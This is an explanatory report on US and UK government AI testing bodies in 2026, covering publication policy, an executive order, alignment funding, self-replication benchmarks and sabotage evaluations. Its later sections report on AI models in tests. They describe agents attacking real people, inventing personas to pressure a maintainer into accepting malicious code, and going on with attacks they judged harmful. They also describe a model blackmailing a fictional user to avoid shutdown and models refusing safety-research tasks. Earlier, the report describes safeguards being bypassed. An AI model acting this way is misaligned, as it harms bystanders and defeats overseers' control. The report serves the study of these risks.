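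NIST also runs AI programs that are separate from the center but easily mistaken for its work. In July 2026 it announced AI Technology Evaluation, a test environment run by its Technology Test and Evaluation Division. The program tests models on data that was not used to train them, so they cannot have memorized the answers. Defense One (2026) described it as "focused on AI model safety analysis", but its first tasks are to analyze images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. A high score will therefore show that a model analyzes images well, but not that it is safe to release.

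## Who sees the test results, and do they affect government decisions?

American officials see what the US center finds in American models, and the companies get feedback, but the public now sees almost none of it. The findings seem to have had little influence on the administration's decision to restrict two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. The UK institute publishes much more, and in November 2026 the prime minister repeated its directors' warnings to Parliament. Neither body can make a company or a government act on what it finds.

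### The halt on publication

The Wall Street Journal first reported the halt on 9 June 2026. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the Journal's account, in which unnamed sources said that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models. The pause was to last while the government carried out an executive order on testing the hacking abilities of frontier models, which President Trump had signed a week earlier. The center could still test models and share its results with other agencies.

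According to the Journal, the instruction came amid growing concern that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The administration gave no public reason. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, told the newspaper only that numerous agencies contributed to the president's AI agenda.

The halt took less from the public than one would think from the headlines. The reports that the center had published since its renaming in 2025 were about Chinese models that anyone could download, with American models as the comparison. Secrecy is sensible for some unreleased models, because a public report that one is exceptionally good at breaking into computers could help foreign spies identify which company's weights are most worth stealing, but this argument hardly applies to the reports the center had been publishing. The last public report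 on an unreleased American model that the center helped to write appears to be the one on o1, from December 2024, and the halt made a return to such reports less likely.

The halt was also incomplete, since the center's assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out in July. Officials may have exempted Chinese models or lifted the instruction without announcing it. The center had also published guidance on control incidents three weeks before Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) said it "has stopped publishing its research", so that claim is too broad. The center has not published a report on an American model in its own right since June.

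Two members of Congress objected in writing, the first being Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina. In *CAISI Letter*, Budd (2026) asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, on 26 June to allow the center's research to be published "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the center's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He welcomed the larger role the order gave the National Security Agency (NSA) and wanted the NSA and the center to work together.

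Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick on 13 August. Khanna (2026) asked Lutnick to justify the block on reports, the removal of the web page about testing agreements, and the changes of director. He also asked whether the center would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship. He requested a reply by 1 September, but none seems to be public.

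Khanna treated the missing propaganda results as part of the same retreat. Those results had last appeared in December 2025, six months before the reported halt, so the halt cannot fully explain their absence. Officials also had some discretion under the AI Action Plan, which required the center to publish such evaluations only "as appropriate".

### The Mythos and Fable decision

Anthropic first gave Mythos only to a limited group of companies and organizations so they could look for security holes. In the week of the Journal's story, it released a public version with more safeguards, apparently Fable. Later that month the administration placed the company under an export control order, a restriction on which foreign countries and people may receive a technology. Anthropic then withdrew both models, according to Gold's CNN report, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*.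 The company presumably had no quick way to tell which of its users were foreign.

Transformer reported that the center seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and that Chris Fall, then the center's director, had received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities. The center has not published any results, so outsiders don't know which abilities it tested, how well the model did, or whether the testers thought their results justified the order.

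The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but according to Transformer, the real contest was among people the president listens to. They included David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick. Transformer also cites Politico's list of seven officials who took part in the first discussions, which includes Cairncross and Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary for industry and security, but not Fall. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday.

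Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. Ryan Baasch, of the White House's National Economic Council, pushed for terms more favorable to industry.

Transformer concludes that the center's evaluations had little influence, which is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. A test that ended days before the order could have helped trigger it, and officials may have discussed the results in unreported meetings. The effort to reopen access better supports Transformer's view, because Transformer credits that effort to two powerful officials and mentions no new test result.

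Test results alone should not settle whether to cut off foreign customers. They can show how well a model breaks into computers, but that decision also depends on trade, alliances and what rival models can already do. Still, officials could have explained how they weighed the model's abilities against these other concerns, and in this case they did not.

The same month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners, and OpenAI agreed. Gold's source said that the company and the administration both considered the model "on par" with Mythos. This implies that somebody had compared the two, but Gold does not report whose tests they relied on. The administration later approved the model, and Transformer reports that the center was again only marginally involved in the decision.

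The companies' own safety documents also include more of the British institute's work than the center's. OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none from the center. The center may have found some that are not listed, since companies choose what to include and the center now does some of its testing in classified settings. But readers of these documents learn nothing about the American government's tests of American models.

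### Executive Order 14409 and the unreleased framework

The order that Trump signed on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, set up a separate route for testing. It is voluntary for developers. Budd's letter and Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describe how it works:

1. The Treasury secretary and the heads of the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop classified benchmarks of how well AI models can hack.
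2. They set a threshold, also classified, above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
3. The NSA's director decides whether a particular model is above the threshold, and when to share the assessment with developers and researchers.
4. Participating developers give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before anyone else receives it.
5. "Trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, then get the model early so that they can strengthen their defenses.

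These steps don't name the center and cover only hacking, not biology or loss of control. Some officials complained to the Journal that the order gave a new group work the center was already doing. But Transformer mentions a report that the center would play a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards. Both could be true if the center supplied the testers and the NSA made the decisions.

The third step could also mean that fewer people see the results. The center's own agreements provide for regular feedback to developers, but under the order a company may have to wait until the NSA's director thinks it appropriate to share the findings. Until then, the company can't fix problems it doesn't know about.

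The agencies then wrote the detailed rules, which the government calls the framework. White House staff explained them to invited companies on 4 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported the same day that the administration did not plan to release them, and the order does not require it to. The rules should cover how the government decides whether a model falls within the scheme, along with confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risks, intellectual property and nondisclosure. American allies and companies that were not invited had to guess at the contents. Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner, a question that matters to the UK institute.

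According to Semafor, some in the industry feared that companies not at the meeting would not join a scheme they knew so little about. Officials still told the invited firms they would promote it at a public event later that month. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the plan a "de facto licensing regime". That seems too strong for a voluntary scheme, but the administration had just used the Mythos order to show what it could do to a company whose model worried it, so a developer might reasonably decide that refusing was too risky.

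Secret benchmarks are easier to defend than secret rules. If the government published the test tasks, developers could train models on them, and attackers might get ideas from them. Publishing rules about intellectual property or the length of a review carries no such danger. The White House cyber office continued to refuse to release documents about the framework in the autumn, after the Protect Democracy Project sued.

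The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments before cleared agencies make the final decision. These centers take no money from developers, and because they already have secure facilities, the extra cost would be manageable. But they work under Defense Department contracts, and the NSA is part of that department, so they would be less independent of the agency whose work they check than of the AI companies.

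The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. That would be a simple improvement, since NIST could do it without disclosing how any model performed.

### The Super Intelligence Force and the informal line to the White House

In October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, which he said would keep the United States dominant in AI. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, also joined. The White House told the Associated Press that Trump had also commissioned a report on risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Sacks, one of the main figures in the dispute over Mythos, seems to sit on that council.

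The force's leaders come from intelligence and defense. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that the appointments presented model safety as a national security matter requiring discretion and secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the center, so it is unclear how the center relates to the force.

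On 8 November the Associated Press reported that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which the story does not name. Its sources were two former government officials who knew about the discussions and asked for anonymity to protect current staff.

Supporters argue that being closer to the president could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The Mythos decision supports their argument. White House officials and cabinet members made it, while the center's director, several levels down in the Commerce Department, joined later for the technical meetings. Direct access to the White House might have put the test results in front of the people deciding.

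Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute the center's findings, for instance out of deference to the technology industry. They have reason to worry, because the White House has already removed one director within days and stopped the center's public reports. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped to see nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such institutions.

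The critics have the stronger case as long as the halt lasts. If the center published its results, outsiders could compare them with what officials claimed, so the White House would run some risk of being caught if it changed a finding. Without publication, even Congress might not notice. An informal arrangement makes this worse because it leaves little written record of who asked for what.

The Associated Press compared the center with the federal agency that crash-tests cars, which publishes its data and sets national safety standards. The center tests models but cannot impose requirements, and it now publishes little. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on civil rights and technology, asked what government testing is for if the largest companies also set up their own evaluations or hire outside firms. One answer is that government testers can use classified knowledge and have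 no client who can dismiss them, but these advantages do little for the public if nobody outside government learns the results.

### A public test by Congress's auditors

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, took a different approach and published a report on 18 November, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026). GAO investigators had secretly tested whether four popular American chatbots would help someone plan an attack. All four refused at first but complied once the investigators bypassed their safeguards. The GAO withheld its prompts and the most sensitive details, and did not reveal which company's chatbot had given which answer.

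Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, requested the test. She promised an early hearing, and possibly a requirement to test models before release. She will chair the Senate's homeland security committee in the new Congress, so the report went to someone who will be able to question companies and officials under oath.

The GAO could publish because it works for Congress, and the White House cannot give it an instruction like the one it gave the center. Its report shows that a government body can warn the public about weak safeguards without telling attackers how to get around them. But because the results are anonymous, they do not help a customer choose the safest chatbot. The test also covered products already on sale in the spring, and it did not measure how much a chatbot's plan adds to what a determined person could find elsewhere. It is a useful check on companies' claims,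 but it does not replace testing a model before its release.

### What the UK institute publishes, and where it stands in government

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public analysis of trends, drew on two years of tests. It included the kind of result that the public rarely gets from the American center. For example, DIGIT reported that the time the institute's testers needed to find a general way past a model's safeguards rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, although they could still get past every system's safeguards. The institute did not intend the report to make policy recommendations.

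The table compares the two bodies' main publications from April to early December 2026.

| Period | US center | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| April–May | Assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking tests of Claude Mythos Preview |
| June | Reported halt to model assessments | Test of whether AI systems admit to being AI; some of its evaluation software |
| July | Assessment of GLM-5.2; joint assessment of Kimi K3 | Joint assessment of Kimi K3 |
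| October | Joint guidance on control incidents | Paper on best practice for developers |
| November–December | Draft guidance on uplift studies | Directors' letter to the prime minister; hacking tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra |

The bodies differ mainly in what they publish about American models. The UK institute still chooses what to release, and in 2024 it kept its biology results private.

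Ministers have also used the institute's findings, or at least spoken soon after their release. In April the institute published its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of the model at the center of the American dispute. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* links the results to an open letter that two ministers sent to British businesses that week. In *AI cyber threats*, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) told business leaders that new AI models were becoming able to do work that had once required rare expertise, and urged company boards to make cybersecurity a priority. The findings probably added urgency to advice the government was already giving.

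The institute's website describes it as a research organization within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. But by September 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, attended Cabinet and held his post in both the Cabinet Office and a business, science and trade department. By then, the Cabinet Office was also answering journalists' questions about the institute.

Jade Leung's second job, as the prime minister's AI adviser, had also given the institute direct access to 10 Downing Street. According to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025), she reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. Two months after she stepped back, the institute's directors wrote to the prime minister themselves, so its access did not depend on her alone.

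### The letter of 29 November 2026

The institute's directors wrote a four-page letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the use of AI to build more capable AI (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham, who had taken office in July, asked the institute to make the letter public, and his office published it on GOV.UK on 30 November.

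The directors drew on three years of research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent research groups. Inc. Russia gives some of their figures. In August, Claude did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26 percent of Anthropic's research tasks, up from less than 1 percent in February. The average OpenAI researcher now manages AI agents that do nearly six eight-hour days of work each day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. Anthropic had not recorded any fully autonomous development of a new model.

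The directors then argued that further automation could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a more capable system, which builds the next. They wrote that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They added that signs of the process may appear only after it has begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which relays Politico's account.

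They also worried about partial automation. If AI systems produce more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check them, and an error they miss could affect the next generation of models. If a researcher's agents do 48 hours of work a day, the figure OpenAI gives, the researcher has about ten minutes to check each hour of it, even if they do nothing else in an eight-hour day.

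The directors believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they wrote that they "remain highly uncertain". They also said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. This does not mean they expected the techniques to fail.

They acknowledged weaknesses in their case. Shortages of computing power or new training data could slow progress, as could AI models' difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. Many of the statistics are the developers' own estimates. Companies that are raising money benefit from appearing close to a breakthrough, so the figures deserve some suspicion, but a rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months is large enough to take seriously even if the ratings are generous.

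Burnham read the directors' main conclusion to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* adds that he wants an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The agreement would be based on human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. He also tasked the institute with publishing details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

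Government testing bodies rarely get such a quick response, but the letter was not the only cause. The week before, a cyberattack had forced services of the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and Burnham believed that the attackers had used AI. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes Tom Ough of the website UnHerd, who thought it had taken both the attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI. The measures were mild toward the companies whose conduct had worried the directors. Burnham asked AI developers to be transparent and offered them the institute's help. The one bill he promised to pass puts duties on essential services, data centers and IT providers, but not on developers' research.

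### Is the institute still fit for purpose?

The institute's lack of legal powers was being debated well before the letter. The governing Labour Party had promised "binding regulation" of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. More than a year after the party came to power, LabourList's opinion article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complained that the government had not introduced a bill. It proposed the institute as the regulator.

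Two events in the summer of 2026 strengthened that case. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough or whether the government was considering legal requirements (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Days later, news broke that Anthropic had not given the institute its latest model. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reports that a Cabinet Office spokesperson replied that the institute was the best-funded in the world and still worked closely with Anthropic.

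In October, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, an article in a magazine for Parliament, whether the institute was still fit for purpose, and described it as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grew. The following month, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, called it "highly effective", citing the dozens of vulnerabilities it had found in models before their release and the skilled people it had brought into government. But they warned that its way of working was under threat because it depends on access to unreleased models and on the goodwill of the companies that own them.

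The disagreement is largely about how much voluntary cooperation can achieve. Developers have let the institute attack unprotected models and read internal documents, and they might show less to a body that could fine them. But voluntary cooperation did not get the institute access to Mythos 5.1. Stuart Harvey, head of the data company Datactic, argues in ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of doing business in the country.

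A law of that kind would probably work best for models that companies want to sell in Britain. It would be weaker if the White House told an American company to withhold a model, because the company would have to disobey one of the two governments and has more to lose at home. It could hardly reach a model that a company uses only in its own laboratories, which is one of the cases that worried the institute's directors most. For these models, the institute planned to draft voluntary standards in the weeks after its letter, covering monitoring, openness about automated research and risk management.

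## What has the UK institute done on loss of control and alignment?

The UK institute has continued and expanded its work on loss of control and alignment since it dropped "safety" from its name in February 2025. It has teams for both subjects, has raised £27 million with partners for outside research, and tests whether models can copy themselves or would sabotage safety research. In July 2026, one of its tests went wrong and a model deceived real people without being instructed to, the clearest such case the institute had seen.

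The government's announcement of the new name gave only misuse risks as examples, but the institute has since published often on loss of control and alignment. On 11 March 2025, AISI's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* named "developers losing control of highly intelligent AI systems" alongside misuse and warned that protections were falling further behind what models can do. AISI lists roughly 70 blog posts from then until late October 2026, and about a quarter deal with loss of control, alignment or closely related subjects, judging by their titles and summaries. This is a rough measure of the institute's work, since one post may report a year of research and another a small software release, but the share is large for a subject missing from the minister's announcement.

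### The research agenda of May 2025

AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, published on 6 May 2025, lists six areas of risk: hacking, dual-use science, crime, AI influence on people, the resilience of society, and "autonomous systems". The last is the institute's term for most of what others call loss of control. It covers AI systems that take harmful action without meaningful human oversight, and misuse that escalates until nobody can stop it. The institute studies whether models could get around the measures that restrain them and whether they are inclined to try.

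The institute's research on other risks also contributes to its work on loss of control. For example, it was studying how well a chatbot can deceive people in a game where a detective questions another player, who may be lying, to work out that player's gender. The institute called such skills a critical link in the chain of events that could lead to loss of control.

The agenda also covers solutions, with one team on safeguards against misuse, one on control and one on alignment. The institute justified the last two by saying that nobody knows a reliable way to prevent a sufficiently capable AI system from getting around its safeguards and causing harm. The control team researches how to limit the damage an untrusted model could do, for instance by monitoring it and restricting its permissions.

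The alignment team works on building systems that would not attempt harm. It started with honesty because an honest AI system could help with the rest of alignment research without the risk of it sabotaging the results. One of the team's main methods is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, now the institute's chief scientist, proposed with colleagues in 2018.

Suppose a company wants to know whether a program of 100,000 lines has a security hole, but nobody has time to read it all. One AI system argues that the program is safe, and another argues that it is not. The second system only has to point to one faulty line, which is all a human judge has to check. If training rewards whichever system convinces the judge, honest answers should win in the long run because they are easier to defend.

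The team looks for "asymptotic guarantees", mathematical proofs that an AI system will be honest in some defined sense if its training has converged, meaning that further training would no longer change it. Researchers then need evidence that real training converges. Both steps have known difficulties. An honest debater may need far longer to find the flaw in an argument than a dishonest one needed to construct it, and training may settle too early if the model never tries the behavior that would have earned the highest reward. The institute was optimistic about solving the first problem but thought a solution might depend on strict assumptions. It also acknowledged that honesty is not enough, since an AI system doing research could be honest and still be wrong.

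The agenda covers only the institute's intentions, and it said it could not publish all its methods and goals because the work is sensitive. The funding and experiments that followed are better evidence of how seriously the institute took these subjects.

### The Alignment Project

In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of just over £15 million for outside researchers. Peter Kyle, the minister who had announced the institute's new name five months earlier, supported it as a way to protect the public from the most serious risks of AI. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* quotes Irving's warning that misaligned systems "could act in ways beyond our ability to control".

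AISI's call for applications, *The Alignment Project*, focused on two main questions, how to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger collective security even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt such actions. These questions are close to the work of the institute's own control and alignment teams, so the fund extended that agenda to universities and nonprofits.

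The first grants came in February 2026. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, there were more than 800 applicants from 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101, helped them improve their plans and budgets, and sent the full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board. Sixty projects got grants. They were spread over eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

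By then the fund had grown to £27 million. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and if the whole sum went to the 60 projects, the average was £450,000. The money came from a mixed group:

- **Public bodies:** the UK institute, UK Research and Innovation, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, and the Canadian research organization CIFAR.
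- **Companies:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services.
- **Philanthropies and investors:** Schmidt Sciences, Renaissance Philanthropy, Halcyon Futures, the Safe AI Fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Sympatico Ventures.

OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. This is a fair concern because the institute also tests OpenAI's models and depends on the company for access to them. The outside reviewers reduce the risk that a donor could steer grants toward research that suits it. But the fund relies on companies the institute studies, and it could shrink if one of them withdrew.

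The winners work in fields including mathematics, economics and cognitive science. One grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for a design called Scientist AI. It addresses the problem that language models train on web text that mixes measurements, opinions, boasts and lies, and can pick up bad habits from the people they imitate.

LawZero's first idea is to record where each piece of text came from and how far to trust it. A model trained this way could learn that a contractor claims a bridge is safe without accepting the claim as true. The second idea is to split the system in two, with one part proposing explanations and the other checking them. The first part might suggest that rust has weakened a cable on the bridge, and the second would judge how well that fits the inspection records. The two parts communicate in ordinary language so that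 people can follow the exchange. LawZero also trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, because a system without goals of its own has less reason to deceive anyone.

A readable exchange helps only if the words reflect what determined the answer and the checker can catch the proposer's mistakes. The design also conflicts with commercial incentives, since AI companies are mostly trying to sell agents that act. The grant pays for research into whether the design works, and the institute had no results to report when it announced the award.

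Two other grants show how broad the fund is. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how rules and incentives, including what an AI system is allowed to remember, can shape its behavior. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose outcomes follow a known probability distribution, which could help developers predict what kind of model a training run will produce.

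In February 2026 the institute said the fund would open applications for a second round that summer. By August the institute had closed applications and written on the project's website that it was unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. This doesn't affect the 60 projects.

### Whether a model could copy itself

A model that could copy itself to other computers and keep running there would be hard to shut down. Letting a model try this on the open internet would be irresponsible, so the institute divided self-replication into component skills. It mapped which skills depend on others and wrote tests for each, using simulated websites and networks.

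The institute published RepliBench in the spring of 2025. In its research agenda, it said the benchmark had 50 tasks and that it considered this the most comprehensive coverage of the risk of models replicating themselves. One task tests whether a model can copy another model's weights unnoticed while doing an ordinary job. Testing skills separately gives early warning because staff can see which ones models have mastered and which they still lack.

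In its December 2025 trends report, the AI Security Institute reported that models from 2023 succeeded on under 5 percent of simplified self-replication tasks, and the best models two years later on over 60 percent. The success rate for full self-replication could be much lower, because a model would have to complete every step. For example, if replication took four steps and a model completed each one 60 percent of the time, it would complete all four in about 13 percent of attempts (0.6⁴), assuming that the steps are independent and that it cannot retry. A model that could retry would do better, and one that always failed at the same step would never succeed.

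The institute also cautioned that an attempt would be unlikely to succeed under real conditions. A company might notice the missing weights, for example, or a hosting provider might shut down the account. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported that the institute had seen autonomy-related abilities only in tightly controlled experiments, and that none of the models had shown harmful or spontaneous behavior. RepliBench tests only capability, so the institute needed other tests to find out what a model would do unprompted.

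### Testing for sabotage

In July 2025 the institute published a report questioning how other researchers test for "scheming", in which AI systems secretly work against their users or developers. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the report criticized many of these studies for relying on anecdotes, lacking a hypothesis or control condition, and drawing exaggerated conclusions. It compared them to the ape-language research of the 1970s, in which excited scientists overinterpreted chimpanzees' signs.

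The best-known example came from Anthropic, whose researchers gave models access to the emails of a fictional user who planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair. The researchers had set out to get the models to blackmail him and had kept closing off other options, which most news coverage did not make clear. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, defended the approach as a deliberately shocking demonstration of the risks. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, took the institute's report as proof that the tests were designed to grab headlines.

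The institute continued to test models for misalignment, and in November 2025 it reported on its tests of Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, a fuller account by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, explains that the institute tested whether a model would sabotage safety research while working as a coding assistant at an AI company. The company might use the model to help make its successor safe, so sabotage could do lasting damage.

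According to AI Tech Connect, the institute also tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and used 270 scenarios. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, simulated the computer by generating the output of each command. The institute took the code from eight real research projects and rewrote it to look like Anthropic's internal work. Using a Claude model to help test other Claude models saves a lot of labor, but the models may share some blind spots.

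Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. But Sonnet 4.5 and the early version of Opus 4.5 often refused to take part in safety research. Refusing openly is much better than pretending to help, since the user knows to find someone else. But the refusals also weaken the main result a little, because a model that declines a task has no opportunity to sabotage it.

Finding no sabotage is also less reassuring when the behavior is rare. If a model sabotaged one task in 1,000, a test of 270 tasks would find no sabotage about three times in four (0.999²⁷⁰). The institute had anticipated this problem and called in its agenda for new ways to find behavior that is unlikely but possible.

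In April 2026 the institute repeated the exercise with newer Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview. Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research* reports that none of the models started any sabotage on its own. The institute tested separately whether a model would continue sabotage already under way.

### The test that went wrong

On 28 July 2026, the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a research system during a routine hacking test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that agents in the test had been acting against real people and organizations on the internet. The activity had begun on 25 July and went unnoticed for up to three days.

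The agents were supposed to break into a simulated company network and find a protected piece of data. Staff compared an existing network with a new one in 122 runs across seven models. Across ten of those runs, agents took 19 actions outside the limits of the test.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
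| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The change needed approval from a volunteer maintainer, and the agent invented people to press for it. The maintainer refused. Agents also sent messages to real people, and one left public notes offering to cooperate with other agents working on the same task. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) adds that Mythos 5 had mistaken two unconnected software developers for legitimate targets because names and keywords happened to match.

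The institute found no resulting real-world harm. It worked with GitHub, the platform that hosted the project, to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. The outcome depended partly on luck, since by the institute's own account only a vigilant person had stopped the agent in several cases.

Several conditions made the behavior more likely:

- Staff had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools.
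- The institute had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking, to measure the models' full abilities.
- In some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible to solve within its limits.
- Nobody had told the agents to leave outside systems alone or not to deceive people.

The faulty prompts do not fully explain this behavior, because some agents did the same even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended. The institute had also assumed that alignment training made explicit prohibitions unnecessary. That was a reasonable guess for older models, but the institute admitted that it had not reconsidered the risk of open internet access quickly enough as models improved.

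The figures are of little use for predicting how Mythos 5 would behave in an office, for example. The public cannot get these models in the configurations the institute tested, and most users do not ask for help breaking into a network. Nine runs out of 43 is an unreliable rate even for hacking tests, because the runs were not independent. Some later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left online. Most of the 19 actions also came from a single agent's sustained effort. The institute wrote that it could not yet tell how likely such behavior was in other settings.

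The July incident was misalignment, but not loss of control as this field usually uses the term. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, and no agent broke out of its isolated environment or attacked the institute's own systems. But the alert came from general network security rather than from anyone watching the test, so for three days the institute did not know what its agents were doing. It has since promised tighter network controls, monitoring during tests, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. It also planned an independent review with METR and began searching about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests for similar behavior.

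In April, the institute found that Mythos Preview did not start sabotaging safety research on its own. Three months later, a related model, Mythos 5, attacked a real software project. The results do not conflict, because the models and tasks were different, but the absence of unprompted sabotage in a simulated AI company was a poor predictor of how the later model would behave in a hacking test with internet access.

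### Why Mythos 5 kept going

The institute published a follow-up on 23 October, with a more careful design than many of the studies it had criticized in 2025. When an agent works for a long time, its software may replace the record of its work with a summary that fits into the model's limited memory. Researchers wrote a standard summary of Mythos 5's work so far, gave it to the model, and then either let the model continue or asked it whether the attack would be harmful. They could change a detail in the summary to see whether it affected the model's behavior.

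The most important change was to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. This did not reduce the attack rate, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026). The model often agreed that an attack would be harmful and then attacked anyway. In its reasoning, it tended to conclude wrongly that a real target was simulated, and never that a simulated target was real.

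The institute called this motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning skewed toward a conclusion the reasoner already favors. The one-sided errors are good evidence for this, because if Mythos 5 had just been bad at telling real targets from simulated ones, it should sometimes have mistaken a simulated target for a real one. The institute saw motivated reasoning less often in Anthropic's less capable models, which suggests that greater capability does not fix the problem and may make it worse.

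Anthropic published its own analysis the same day. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Anthropic restarted the test many times from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of these replays, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. The 83 percent applies only to runs that had already reached that point, and most Mythos 5 runs in the original test never took an unsanctioned action. The comparison with the other models is more informative because all of them started from the same point under similar conditions.

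Anthropic also said that its internal systems would have flagged the behavior immediately. The incident cannot show whether that is true, because the institute ran its test without the safeguards that Anthropic uses for its general releases.

### GPT-6 Astra in a simulation

The institute also looked for similar behavior in simulations, where a model could not harm anyone. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release and published the results on 28 September 2026. The Mythos 5 agent had tried a supply-chain attack in July, which means it tried to compromise software that other people rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack on targets outside the test's scope in 29.2 percent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent and GPT-5.5 in none.

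Both percentages would fit 48 runs per model, with 14 attacks by GPT-6 Astra and three by GPT-5.6 Sol. If so, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but GPT-6 Astra's true rate under these conditions could be anywhere from about 18 to 43 percent. The ranking of the models is therefore more reliable than the exact figures.

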